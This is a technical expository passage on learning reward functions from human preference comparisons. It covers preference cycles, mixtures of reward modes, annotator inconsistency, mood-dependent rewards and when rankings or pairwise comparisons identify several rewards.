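One reward could match all the pooled percentages for A, T and C, but no single reward can match pooled preferences that form a cycle, which can happen even when each person is consistent. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. A third of people rank X ≻ Y ≻ Z, a third rank Y ≻ Z ≻ X, and a third rank Z ≻ X ≻ Y. Two thirds then prefer X to Y, two thirds Y to Z, and two thirds Z to X.

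*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) explains why no single reward fits such answers. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that one option in a pair is chosen two thirds of the time only if its reward is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ higher than the other's. The three gaps around the circle would then add up to 2.08, but for any reward function they must add up to zero, since the last step returns to the starting point.

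Two groups are enough to produce a cycle if the smaller one has stronger preferences. Let 60% of the answers come from drivers with a mild preference for speed, who give A, M and T rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The other 40% come from drivers who strongly prefer caution and give them −5, 0 and 5. The pooled answers are:

- A beats T, with 53%.
- T beats M, with 56%.
- M beats A, with 56%.

The cycle arises because people with weak preferences answer less consistently. Between A and T, the drivers who like speed pick A 88% of the time, which is just enough to give A a majority because they are the larger group. Between neighbouring speeds, they pick the faster turn only 73% of the time, while the cautious drivers pick the slower one 99% of the time. If the two groups were the same size, there could be no cycle, because the majorities would follow the average rewards, which always have a single order.

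When the pooled answers form a cycle, the reward depends heavily on which pairs people compared. If they compare all three pairs equally often, T comes first, with M 0.04 below T and A 0.04 below M. If nobody compares A with T, the order is the same, but each gap is 0.24. If nobody compares T with M, M comes first, and if nobody compares M with A, A comes first. Pásztor and colleagues make the same point using the paradox with three groups, where any of the three options can win, depending on the comparisons in the dataset.

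Dong and colleagues also measure how far a single reward falls short of the pooled percentages. They split the shortfall into two parts. The first arises because the features cannot tell some behaviours apart. The second, called the agreement cost, arises because no single reward matches the percentages for the behaviours that remain distinct. More detailed features reduce the first part but can increase the second by revealing more conflicts. In tests on simulated answers, joke ratings, sushi rankings and votes on chatbot dialogues, the first part generally shrank and the second generally grew as the number of dimensions increased. The total shortfall was often lowest at an intermediate number.

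If each richer set of features contains the poorer one, a reward can always ignore the additional detail, so the best possible fit cannot get worse. Cycles alone therefore cannot explain a rise in the total, which must come from the fitting procedure or some extra limit on the reward.

The agreement cost can be positive even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. For example, if an aggressive mode that gives 60% of the answers scores A, M and T at 3, 1 and −3, and the timid mode ranks them in the reverse order, the majorities form a consistent order, A ≻ M ≻ T, but no single reward matches all three percentages. The cost can also be zero when there is a serious conflict, as with A, T and C, because it compares the pooled reward with the pooled percentages and not with either driver's preferences.

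### One reward against two in simulation

Myers and colleagues tested whether a second reward helps. They simulated 100 pairs of experts, giving each expert a random linear reward and each pair a random mixing weight. For each of 15 questions per pair, one of the two experts ranked six randomly chosen behaviours. The rankings did not identify which expert had given them. They then fitted either one linear reward or a mixture of two to the rankings.

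Myers and colleagues measured the error as the squared distance between the learned weights and the true ones. With two rewards, the error fell as more answers came in. With one reward, the median error stayed roughly flat and the mean grew erratically. They attribute the growth mostly to pairs of experts with very different weights, where learning a single reward recovered neither expert's weights.

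The measure itself puts the single reward at a disadvantage. Its one set of weights, $\hat\omega$, has to be close to both true sets, $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$, because the error adds the two distances:

$$\|\omega_1 - \hat\omega\|^2 + \|\omega_2 - \hat\omega\|^2 \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\omega_1 - \omega_2\|^2$$

A single reward has the smallest possible error when its weights are halfway between the two experts' weights. Since the true weights came from a standard normal distribution, this minimum is on average half the error of a program that sets every weight to zero. So the single reward could never have done well on this measure, even if it had recommended behaviours that both experts liked.

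Scoring models on their predictions is a fairer test. In a simulation with five true rewards, Myers and colleagues fitted models with one, three, five or seven rewards and measured how well each predicted new rankings. Only the model with one reward did significantly worse.

They also compared one reward with two on rankings from real people. In one task, 24 people ranked the flights of a simulated lunar lander. For each question, they were instructed to favour either a soft landing or staying in the air as long as possible, but the program did not receive that instruction. The average log-probability of new rankings was −8.23 with one reward and −5.91 with two. Guessing equally among the 720 possible orders would score −6.58, so the single reward predicted the rankings worse than guessing would. In the other task, pairs of people ranked a robot's ways of putting away a banana. The scores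 were −5.21 with one reward and −4.70 with two, and the difference was not statistically significant.

However, the single reward in this comparison was crude. It added up the features of the top behaviour in each ranking and ignored the order of the other five. Fitting one reward to the complete rankings would probably have done better, since the program could at least have learned to make less confident predictions.

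All the rewards in these experiments were linear, including those in the mixtures. The simulated experts' own rewards were also linear, so two linear rewards could describe each pair of experts exactly. The experiments therefore show that one linear reward is a poor substitute for two. They do not test how much of the gap a more flexible single reward would close, such as one that gives high scores to both soft landings and long flights.

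## Indifference, noise, changing moods and different people

Conflicting answers do not always call for a second reward. Suppose people choose between A and T many times and each turn wins half the time. At least four things can produce this split:

- The user is indifferent between the two turns and picks one at random.
- The user has a preference but answers carelessly.
- The user's ranking changes with mood or situation, as when a timid driver is in a hurry.
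- The answers come from different people, half of them aggressive and half timid.

One reward is enough for the indifferent user. Without its linear term, the quadratic reward becomes $R(x) = 4.5x^2$, which gives 4.5 to both A and T and 0 to C. This reward has two equally high peaks, predicts the 50% split, and correctly describes the user's preferences. The robot can carry out either turn without any loss to the user. A user's acceptance of both behaviours therefore does not by itself justify learning several rewards.

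Careless answers can shrink the gaps between learned rewards without changing their order. Suppose a driver whose rewards for A, T and C are 5, 3 and 0 answers a fifth of all questions by tossing a coin. The driver then picks A over T 80% of the time instead of 88%, T over C 86% instead of 95%, and A over C 89% instead of 99%. No single set of rewards matches all three figures, but the best fit still ranks A ≻ T ≻ C, with smaller gaps. The splits all reach 50% only if the driver answers every question by tossing a coin, in which case the answers contain no information about the driver's preferences.

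For the timid driver in a hurry, it depends on what the program knows. Let $h$ be 1 when the driver is in a hurry and −1 otherwise. If the program can observe $h$, one reward will do:

$$R(x, h) = hx + 4.5x^2$$

The gap between A and T is $2h$, so A is 2 above T when the driver is in a hurry and 2 below it otherwise. If the program can't observe $h$, the answers come from two hidden modes, and a single reward that depends only on $x$ ties A and T. This tie is always wrong, because the driver always has a preference. The same problem arises when the answers come from different people, except that the hidden variable is the person's identity instead of the hurry.

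An even split alone doesn't show that a user is indifferent, though economists have long read it that way. *Time will tell* (2018) traces the practice to Mosteller and Nogee, who in 1951 used it to estimate how much people value risky options. Asking about C as well still doesn't establish indifference, because the even mix of aggressive and timid drivers in the earlier example can match an indifferent user on all three pairs.

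### Asking twice

Two answers from one person in one mood reveal more. Suppose a user chooses between an aggressive and a timid turn, and a little later chooses between another aggressive turn and another timid one. An indifferent user picks the same style twice 50% of the time. A user with two equally common modes and a reward gap of 2 does so more often, because both answers come from the same mode:

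$$0.881^2 + 0.119^2 \approx 0.79$$

A user who always prefers A by 2 also repeats the same style 79% of the time. That user picks A in 88% of answers, and independent answers with that share would agree 79% of the time. If the share were 50%, independent answers would agree only half the time. Agreement therefore indicates changing preferences only when it exceeds the level that the overall share predicts.

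Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, turns this idea into a model. Let $p$ be the probability that the person truly prefers T during a session, and $e$ the probability of an error on any one answer. Then

$$P(\text{A twice}) = (1-p)(1-e)^2 + pe^2$$
$$P(\text{T twice}) = p(1-e)^2 + (1-p)e^2$$
$$P(\text{A, then T}) = P(\text{T, then A}) = e(1-e)$$

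The chance of switching is $2e(1-e)$, whatever $p$ is, so the share of pairs with a switch determines the error rate $e$, and the overall share then determines $p$. If 21% of the pairs contain a switch, $e$ is about 0.12, and a 50% overall share means $p$ is 0.5. For an indifferent user, half the pairs contain a switch, so $e$ is 0.5 and $p$ has no effect on the answers.

Critics argued that a model becomes untestable if it lets true preferences change. Birnbaum replies that such a model still predicts as many switches from A to T as from T to A, so a clear imbalance would refute it.

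In the experimental design that Birnbaum describes, many unrelated questions separate the two versions of a question, which makes it harder to repeat an answer from memory. The design may also swap the response buttons between versions, so that a habit of pressing the left one doesn't look like a preference. In earlier experiments by Birnbaum and Bahra, some people reversed their answers to all 20 questions from one block of questions to another. If every answer were an independent coin toss, the chance of this would be about one in a million.

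The same equations describe one person who changes and a group of people who differ. To tell these cases apart, the program also needs a record of who gave each answer, so that it can compare a person's answers from different sessions. The table assumes that a person's moods in different sessions are unrelated, and it uses the rewards of the two modes from the earlier example.

| Source of the answers | A over T | A over C | Same style twice in one session | Same style from one person in two sessions |
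|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent user | 50% | 93% | 50% | 50% |
| User who answers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One user with two moods | 50% | 93% | 79% | 50% |
| Two kinds of people | 50% | 93% | 79% | 79% |

The test needs a fair number of answers. If a program asks 20 pairs of questions and requires at least 15 matches, it detects the user with two moods 77% of the time and wrongly flags an indifferent user 2% of the time. The match rate falls from 79% to 61% if the reward gap is 1 instead of 2, and to 67% if the mood changes between the two questions in one pair out of five.

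### How consistent people are

People seem to change between sessions, though less than they differ from each other. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) fitted a separate model to each participant's moral choices in each session. In its two studies, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of choices, against a baseline of about 88%. Models of different people agreed on 73 to 75%. Measured from the baseline, the change within a person was a little over half as large as the difference between people, which is too much to ignore if the aim is to give each person one fixed reward.

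Some answers may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for annotators who had rated nearly the same chatbot exchange more than once. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PRISM, a public dataset of such ratings, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of pairs of similar exchanges. Across all annotators, only 20% of these pairs had scores that far apart, so the annotators who rated many of them must have been more consistent.

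Steady indifference can't explain the scores for "Hello", because an indifferent person would give the same score each time. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as answers without an underlying preference and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. One of the 14 was a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person scored 87 and 54. The reply can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind. This resembles a change of mood, since both reactions are genuine. But the classification relies largely on the content of each exchange, so the proportions are rough.

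Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, which counts against the simpler explanation that annotators are careless. They accept that a richer noise model could fit the inconsistent answers, but object that the causes need different remedies. In their view, a developer should discard an answer that contains no preference, but may want to keep one that depends on context.

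### Ties, sliders and accept-or-reject labels

An indifferent user who is asked "A or T?" has to pick one arbitrarily. Other kinds of answer avoid this, and some also distinguish indifference from changing moods without a second question.

One option is a third button, "about equal". An indifferent user can press it every time, while a user with two moods seldom has reason to. Bıyık extends the idea to a slider that runs from −1 (T is much better) to 1 (A is much better). In this model, the slider position is proportional to the reward gap until the slider reaches its end. The program then adds a normally distributed error and rounds to the nearest available position. With only the positions −1, 0 and 1, the slider offers the same three choices as the buttons.

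Suppose the slider reaches its end at a gap of 2.5, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.3. A user with two moods and a gap of 2 aims for 0.8 in one mood and −0.8 in the other, while an indifferent user aims for 0. Both users' answers average zero, but those of the user with two moods form two separate clusters. With three buttons instead of a slider, the indifferent user presses "about equal" 90% of the time, and the user with two moods presses it 16% of the time.

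The program still has to use this information. Bıyık fits a single reward to the slider answers, and for the user with two moods, the best single reward again gives A and T the same value. That reward would fit the percentages perfectly if the user made plain choices between A and T, but it fits the slider answers visibly badly, since a typical answer is 2.7 standard deviations from the prediction.

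These answers are reliable only if people use the buttons as intended. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that survey results shift dramatically when people can answer "I don't know". Someone without an opinion may press "about equal", and the program would then record a tie between two behaviours that the person has never compared. Response times might help. *Time will tell* uses them to recover preferences from noisy choices, on the principle that people decide faster when one option is clearly better. A driver with two moods should then choose quickly in both moods but pick opposite options, while an indifferent driver should hesitate.

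Accept-or-reject labels answer a different question. Comparisons reveal that A is better than C but not whether either is good enough. Bıyık models labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" with thresholds on the reward. With two labels there is one threshold $B$, and the probability of accepting a behaviour is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R - B)/\sigma}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Suppose $B$ is 2 and $\sigma$ is 0.5. An aggressive driver with rewards of 5, 3 and 0 accepts A more than 99% of the time, T 88% of the time and C only 2% of the time. This driver accepts both safe turns and still clearly prefers one of them.

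Labels are useful when a bad behaviour is unpleasant to experience. Bıyık applies them to a leg exoskeleton, whose wearer labels each way of walking and compares it with the previous one. The program uses the lowest label to learn which region to avoid, and the comparisons to rank the rest. But labels alone don't reveal modes. An even mix of aggressive and timid drivers accepts each safe turn 94% of the time, and so could a group of indifferent drivers.

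### Annotators who differ in reliability

Recent work on language models often describes differences between annotators with a single number, $\beta$. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that this is the rationality coefficient Bıyık also uses, with a separate value for each annotator. It multiplies a reward that all annotators share. An annotator with a high $\beta$ nearly always picks the option with the higher reward, and one with a $\beta$ of zero chooses at random. This is a sensible model of carelessness, and it lets the program give less weight to people who answer at random.

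A shared reward with a separate $\beta$ for each annotator can't represent the disagreement about the left turn. If the shared reward ranks A ≻ T ≻ C, every annotator with a positive $\beta$ has that same order. A negative $\beta$ reverses the whole order to C ≻ T ≻ A, which puts the accident first. No value of $\beta$ gives T ≻ A ≻ C.

The model instead treats a minority as unreliable. Suppose most annotators are aggressive, so the shared reward is close to theirs, with 2 for A, 0 for T and −2 for C. A timid annotator, whose rewards are 0, 2 and −2, answers just as carefully. Yet the $\beta$ that best fits the timid annotator's answers is about 0.32, compared with 1 for an aggressive annotator. With a $\beta$ of 0.32, the model predicts that the timid annotator will pick A over T 65% of the time, when the true figure is 12%.

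Some methods that Liu and colleagues review use $\beta$ to decide which annotators to ask, and such a method could stop asking the timid annotator.

Discarding inconsistent annotators to reduce noise carries a similar risk, because it can also change whose opinions count. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated content as more harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Part of this gap may be a ceiling effect, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

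Newer models let reliability vary with the type of prompt or the annotator's background. This helps when an annotator is careful about some subjects and not others, but a positive $\beta$ still never reverses a preference. Liu and colleagues describe personalised reward models, whose weights depend on information about the annotator. These models can rank A first for one person and T first for another, but a person's ranking stays the same from one answer to the next unless the information about them changes.

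### Why sorting by person is not enough

A less demanding form of personalisation is to sort annotators into a few groups and learn one reward for each. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried this with 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The general method assigns each person to the reward that best explains all of that person's answers. With two groups, the rewards predicted the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, against 52.1% for a single reward. All three are close to guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the groups are real.

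Even with accurate rewards, the method has no suitable group for a driver who is aggressive half the time and timid half the time. Both rewards explain this driver's answers equally well, so the method assigns the driver to a group by chance. If the driver lands in the aggressive group, the program predicts A over T with 88% confidence and is wrong half the time. Its average penalty is then 1.13, which is worse than the 0.69 of a program that always predicts 50%. A separate reward for this driver would do no better than 0.69, because it would rate A and T equally.

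Bıyık makes the same objection to sorting by person, using the example of the timid driver in a hurry. Labelling the answers by mode would avoid the problem, but it is often unclear which drives should count as aggressive. The alternative is to model how a person moves from one mode to another.

### A reward for each mood

Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, model how a driver's reward changes over time. In their example, another car suddenly cuts in front of a calm driver. The driver thinks a more aggressive style would have left no gap, and may become aggressive and speed up to keep out the next car that tries to merge. A program that fits one reward would treat this change as noise.

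The model has two parts. The first is a linear reward for each mood, with the usual Bradley-Terry rule for choices within a mood. The second is a rule for moving between moods. Each mood $j$ has another set of weights, $u_j$, which measures how useful that mood would have been in the situation the user has just experienced. If $\phi$ stands for the features of that experience, the probability of moving from mood $i$ to mood $j$ is proportional to

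$$G_{ij}\, e^{u_j \cdot \phi}$$

The designer chooses the table $G$ in advance, and can use it to forbid some mood changes, such as a jump from defensive to aggressive driving without a neutral mood in between, or to forbid all changes, so that each user keeps one mood.

Each question starts with a clip that requires no answer and is meant to put the user in a mood. The user then chooses between two continuations of that clip, and then between two continuations of the chosen one. Theorems on mixtures of rewards show that isolated pairwise comparisons are generally not enough to recover several rewards. Linking the choices is meant to get around this limit.

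An invented example shows how the links help. A driver is in the aggressive mood 20% of the time after a calm clip and 80% of the time after a clip in which another car cuts in. With a reward gap of 2 in each mood, the driver picks the aggressive continuation 27% of the time after the calm clip and 73% of the time after the cut-in clip. If both clips are equally common, the overall share is 50%, and a program that ignores the clips has only that figure to learn from.

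Basu and colleagues tested a simplified version with two moods and a table $G$ that treats all changes as equally likely. The next mood then depends only on what the user has just seen, not on the previous mood. This suits irritation at another driver better than being late for work, which lasts whatever the other cars do. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) presents a psychological model that handles lasting moods more naturally, because true preferences drift gradually and random errors are modelled separately.

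After each pair of answers, the program again uses Bayes' rule to update its estimates of both sets of reward weights and of the rule for changing moods. Since the numbering of the moods is arbitrary, Basu and colleagues fix it by requiring the first weight in $u_1$ to be larger than the first weight in $u_2$. The program chooses the question for which the four possible pairs of answers are, by its estimates, closest to equally likely. This older selection method can favour questions that the user can answer only by guessing.

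The driving simulation used five features: speed, distance to the edges of the road, closeness to a lane centre, closeness to other cars, and alignment with the road. The program chose its questions from a set of 10,000 random ones. Basu and colleagues measured success by the cosine of the angle between the learned and the true weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

The first simulated users made no errors and always moved to the more probable mood. With these users, the program learned one of the two rewards faster when it chose its questions than when it asked random ones. With five users who answered noisily, it still learned both rewards and the rule for changing moods, but the rule took longer. The results for these five users cover up to 2,000 questions, far more than a real passenger would answer. The program also learned a reward faster when the user was more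 often in the corresponding mood, because more of the answers then gave information about that reward.

The study with real people was less conclusive. Basu and colleagues first learned a general model from 50 questions and used it as the starting point for each of ten users. The users then watched an opening clip followed by five possible continuations, and rated on a seven-point scale how much they would like to ride in each car. Two of the cars followed the learned rewards, two followed randomly altered versions of them, and one followed a much more heavily altered reward. The cars with the learned rewards got the highest ratings, by a statistically significant margin.

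But the two rewards learned for each user were nearly the same. Their average values differed by 6 to 12%, and the users' ratings did not depend significantly on mood. Basu and colleagues suggest that legal driving limits how much the rewards can differ, and that a simulator may not make people angry or frustrated. Starting every user from the same general model may also have kept the two rewards similar. The ratings do not show that two rewards work better than one, because none of the five cars followed a single reward learned from the same answers.

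## When comparisons can reveal the separate rewards

A program that fits two rewards always returns two, even if a very different pair would explain the answers equally well. A model is identifiable if no two settings of its rewards and mixing weights predict the same percentages for every possible answer. If two settings do predict the same percentages, collecting more answers of the same kind cannot show which is right.

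The definition ignores harmless ambiguities, such as adding a constant to all of a mode's rewards or swapping the modes' labels. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) also ignore label switching, and they merge modes with identical rewards because splitting one mode into two copies is harmless too.

### Four replies and two explanations

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give an example of an ambiguity that is not harmless. It involves four chatbot replies, numbered 1 to 4 here because the letters A and C already stand for left turns. People never make mistakes, and they come from one of these two mixtures:

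| | Half of the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel mixture | 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 | 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 |
| Crossed mixture | 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 | 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 |

In both mixtures, everybody ranks options 1 and 2 above options 3 and 4. Half prefer 1 to 2, and half prefer 3 to 4. The mixtures differ only in how these preferences are paired. In the parallel mixture, people who prefer 1 to 2 also prefer 3 to 4, while in the crossed mixture they prefer 4 to 3.

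No set of two or three replies can reveal this link, because it contains at most one of the disputed pairs. For example, the ranking of replies 1, 3 and 4 is 1 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 half the time and 1 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 half the time under both mixtures. Rankings of all four replies distinguish the mixtures, since 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 is common in one and never occurs in the other. Two comparisons from the same person, one of 1 with 2 and one of 3 with 4, also distinguish them.

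The ambiguity matters when a system acts on the separate rewards. If the system knows that a user prefers option 1 to option 2 but can only offer option 3 or 4, the wrong mixture leads it to the wrong choice for every user.

Real people make mistakes, and because of these mistakes, anonymous comparisons can have different win rates in the two mixtures. Suppose each mode gives its four replies rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from best to worst, and people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model. In the parallel mixture, reply 1's reward is 2 higher than reply 3's in both modes, so reply 1 wins 88% of the time. In the crossed mixture, the gap is 3 in one mode and 1 in the other, so reply 1 wins 84% of the time on average.

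The difference is small, though, so a program would need about 850 anonymous comparisons of replies 1 and 3 to choose between these two mixtures with a 5% risk of error either way. If each person compared 1 with 2 and also 3 with 4, answers from about 57 people would be enough. In the parallel mixture, 61% of people would pick the lower-numbered reply both times or the higher-numbered reply both times, against 39% in the crossed mixture. These linked answers are also safer evidence, because the gap between 88% and 84% exists only because the Bradley-Terry formula assumes a particular shape for people's mistakes.

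### Three behaviours are too few for two modes

Zhao, Piech and Xia studied when complete rankings are enough, assuming that each mode follows the Plackett-Luce model. They proved that a mixture of $k$ modes over $m$ items is not identifiable when

$$k \geq \frac{m+1}{2}$$

For two modes, this covers every set of up to three items. The left turn with A, T and C has only three, so the theorem does not guarantee that the separate rewards can be recovered, even if everybody ranks all three turns.

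The recipe in the proof produces a concrete failure. Replace the accident with a second timid turn, T′, which everybody likes exactly as much as T. These two mixtures then predict the same percentages for all six rankings:

| | Share of the answers | Chance of ranking A first | Reward of A minus reward of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody prefers A | 70% | 40% | 0.29 |
| | 30% | 80% | 2.08 |
| A minority prefers T | 20% | 20% | −0.69 |
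| | 80% | 60% | 1.10 |

Under both mixtures, A comes first in 52% of the rankings, second in 29% and last in 19%. T and T′ are interchangeable, so the rankings contain no other information, and no number of them could reveal whether there is a timid minority.

The proof works because all items except one are equally good within each mode. The probability of a ranking then depends only on that item's position. There are $m$ positions, so $m$ numbers describe everything a mode predicts. The predictions of $2k$ different modes can be written as columns of $m$ numbers. If $2k$ is greater than $m$, the columns are linearly dependent, so some nontrivial weighted sum of them is zero. Moving the columns with negative weights to the other side of the equation gives two mixtures that predict the same rankings.

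Each side must also have exactly $k$ modes. Zhao and colleagues ensure this with a formula that gives the weights alternating signs when the modes are in order. In the example, the chances of ranking A first are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and neighbouring values belong to different mixtures.

This doesn't prove that every mixture over three items fails. For A, T and C, the six rankings give five independent percentages. A mixture of two modes has five unknowns: two reward gaps for each mode and a mixing weight. Since there are exactly as many percentages as unknowns, some settings may be recoverable.

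### How long the rankings have to be

Zhao and colleagues proved that a mixture of two Plackett-Luce modes can always be identified from complete rankings of four or more items.

This proof uses the column argument in reverse. If the columns of any four different modes are linearly independent, no mixture of two modes can match a different mixture. Suppose the columns were dependent. In the simplest case, each mode's chance of ranking the first item at the top would be a root of the same polynomial. That polynomial has degree at most three and so at most three roots, which means two of the four modes would be identical, contradicting the assumption that they differ. The other cases need more algebra but lead to the same kind of contradiction.

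For more than two modes, Zhao and colleagues proved a weaker property. A mixture is generically identifiable if the settings that fail have measure zero, which means that rewards and mixing weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution would have no chance of landing on one. This holds for $m \geq 6$ items when

$$k \leq \left\lfloor \frac{m-2}{2} \right\rfloor!$$

The brackets round down and the exclamation mark is a factorial, so the number of modes grows quickly with the length of the ranking.

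| Items in each ranking | Modes for which some settings fail | Modes for which almost all settings work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 or more | 2 (no exceptions) |
| 6 | 4 or more | up to 2 |
| 8 | 5 or more | up to 6 |
| 10 | 6 or more | up to 24 |

The case of five modes and rankings of eight falls in both columns because failing settings exist but are vanishingly rare. The case of three modes and rankings of six falls in neither, and Zhao and colleagues conjecture that no settings fail there.

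The proof of the generic result divides the items into three groups. Under the Plackett-Luce model with the mode fixed, a person's ranking within one group is independent of their rankings within the others. The joint probability of the three rankings is therefore a product of three probabilities for each mode, and a weighted sum of such products for the mixture. Allman and colleagues had already proved that such a sum can almost always be decomposed in only one way if each group has enough possible rankings.

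Six items form three pairs. The three comparisons have eight possible combinations of answers, whose percentages sum to 100, so seven of the percentages are independent. This exactly matches the seven unknowns for two modes: the mixing weight and three probabilities for each mode.

The theorems have consequences for published results. Zhao and colleagues discuss Gormley and Murphy's well-known analysis of an Irish election, which fitted four modes to rankings of five candidates and interpreted the modes as voting blocs. With five candidates, even three modes are not identifiable in the strict sense, and the theorem on generic identifiability applies only to six or more candidates. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the votes equally well. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that one exists, only that Gormley and Murphy should have addressed the possibility.

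### Ranking a few behaviours out of many

In these theorems, people rank every item, but a robot may have hundreds of possible behaviours, too many for anyone to rank. Myers and colleagues extended the generic result to questions that each show $K$ behaviours from a larger set. The extended result holds for up to $\lfloor (K-2)/2 \rfloor!$ modes.

They argue by contradiction. Suppose two different settings predict the same rankings for every question. The settings must differ in a mixing weight or in the reward gap between some two behaviours. Take a question that includes those two behaviours. Restricted to that question's $K$ behaviours, the settings still differ but predict the same complete rankings. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues rules this out, apart from the exceptional settings.

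The formula allows only one mode for rankings of four or five behaviours and two modes for rankings of six, so Myers and colleagues asked people to rank six at a time in their two-mode experiments.

Six items are more than necessary for two modes. The theorem for two modes needed only four, and Zhao and Xia (2019) proved in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* that rankings of four items are enough however large the full set is. The factorial formula gives six because its proof has to work for any number of modes.

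Myers and colleagues chose six partly because longer rankings contain more information. Six behaviours have 720 possible orders and four have 24, so one ranking gives at most 9.5 bits instead of 4.6, but the person has to watch two more clips. For three to six modes, the formula requires rankings of eight, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that long rankings might take people too much time.

The theorem without exceptions has another advantage for robots. The phrase "almost all settings" applies when each behaviour's reward can take any value, but Myers and colleagues use rewards that are linear in a few features. Six behaviours have five independent reward gaps. The eight features of their lunar lander are usually enough to produce any combination of these gaps, but the three features in one of their simulations are not. The rewards in that simulation therefore lie in a thin slice of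 the possible ones, and every reward in that slice could in principle be an exception.

The same simulation had five modes and rankings of six items, well beyond what the formula covers, yet the mixtures still predicted better than the single reward. This can happen because two parameter settings that fit the rankings equally well also predict further rankings of the same kind equally well. Identifiability does matter when a system acts on one of the separate rewards, or when somebody interprets the modes as kinds of people.

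Zhao and Xia also looked for the least demanding questions that work. If people only rank pairs, or only pairs and triples, some mixtures of two modes remain ambiguous no matter how many items there are. However, nobody has to rank four items. It is enough if people pick the best item from sets of two, three and four, and each pick may come from a different person. The trick is that picks reveal the top of a ranking indirectly:

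$$P(1 \text{ first}, 2 \text{ second}) = P(2 \text{ best of } \{2,3,4\}) - P(2 \text{ best of } \{1,2,3,4\})$$

Item 2 can beat items 3 and 4 either by coming first overall or by coming second to item 1. Subtracting the cases where it comes first leaves the cases where it comes second.

The result depends on people making mistakes in the way the model assumes. If they make no mistakes, the parallel and crossed mixtures produce the same picks from every set, including the set of all four replies. A developer who doubts the Plackett-Luce formula has good reason to collect whole rankings anyway.

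### What anonymous pairs can reveal

Pairwise comparisons are the most common kind of feedback, so it matters whether they can teach more than one reward. Myers and colleagues correctly explain that one can construct cases in which pairwise comparisons are not sufficient, but this doesn't support their claim that the work of Zhao and colleagues makes it "impossible" to extend comparison-based reward learning to several rewards.

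Pairwise comparisons can reveal the separate rewards only if they give at least as many percentages as there are unknowns. With $n$ behaviours, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, each with its own percentage. Each of the two modes has $n-1$ reward gaps, and there is one mixing weight, which makes $2n-1$ unknowns. Four behaviours give 6 percentages for 7 unknowns, so infinitely many settings fit. Five behaviours give 10 percentages for 9 unknowns, which may be enough.

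A system with enough equations can still have more than one solution, and the question stayed open for years. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) settled it in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proving that anonymous pairwise comparisons of five or more behaviours generically identify two Bradley-Terry modes and their mixing weights.

Zhang and colleagues turn the equations for the percentages into polynomials. They then use computer algebra to solve one example with five items, in which 30% of the answers come from one mode and 70% from the other. The equations have exactly two solutions, the true setting and the same setting with the labels swapped. A theorem from algebraic geometry extends this count from one well-behaved example to almost all settings. Each additional item adds two unknowns, which satisfy a set of linear equations, so the result also holds for any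 larger number of items.

It is easy to find cases where comparisons can't reveal the separate rewards. Suppose everybody likes all the behaviours equally except A, which half of the people rate 2 higher than the other behaviours and half rate 2 lower. People then split evenly on every pair, exactly as if everybody were indifferent, and adding more timid turns to the comparison doesn't help.

Exact ties like these have measure zero, but near-ties are common. Two timid turns can be almost the same, and so can two wordings of a chatbot's reply. As a setting approaches an exception, the number of answers needed to recover that setting grows without limit. The theorem gives no bound on this number, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a program could find the solution in a reasonable time from a reasonable amount of data.

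An even split between the modes also has measure zero among all possible mixing weights, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to it. For that case, Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result by Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, who used comparisons of pairs and choices from sets of three.

These results can be put side by side for two modes:

| Each answer | Identifies every mixture? | Identifies almost every mixture? |
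|---|---|---|
| Better of two | No | Yes, with five or more behaviours |
| Best of three | No | Yes, with four or more |
| Ranking of three | No | Yes, with four or more |
| Ranking of four | Yes, with four or more | Yes, with four or more |

The first three entries in the middle column and the ranking of four come from Zhao and Xia, and the generic results for two and three from Zhang and colleagues. (A ranking of three includes the best of the three, so it can't do worse.)

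Some work on language models reaches more pessimistic conclusions about pairwise comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises an argument by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis that two-way labels can mix different groups' preferences so that they cannot be separated without additional structure. They recommend three-way preferences or other richer feedback. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous preferences do not determine even the average reward.

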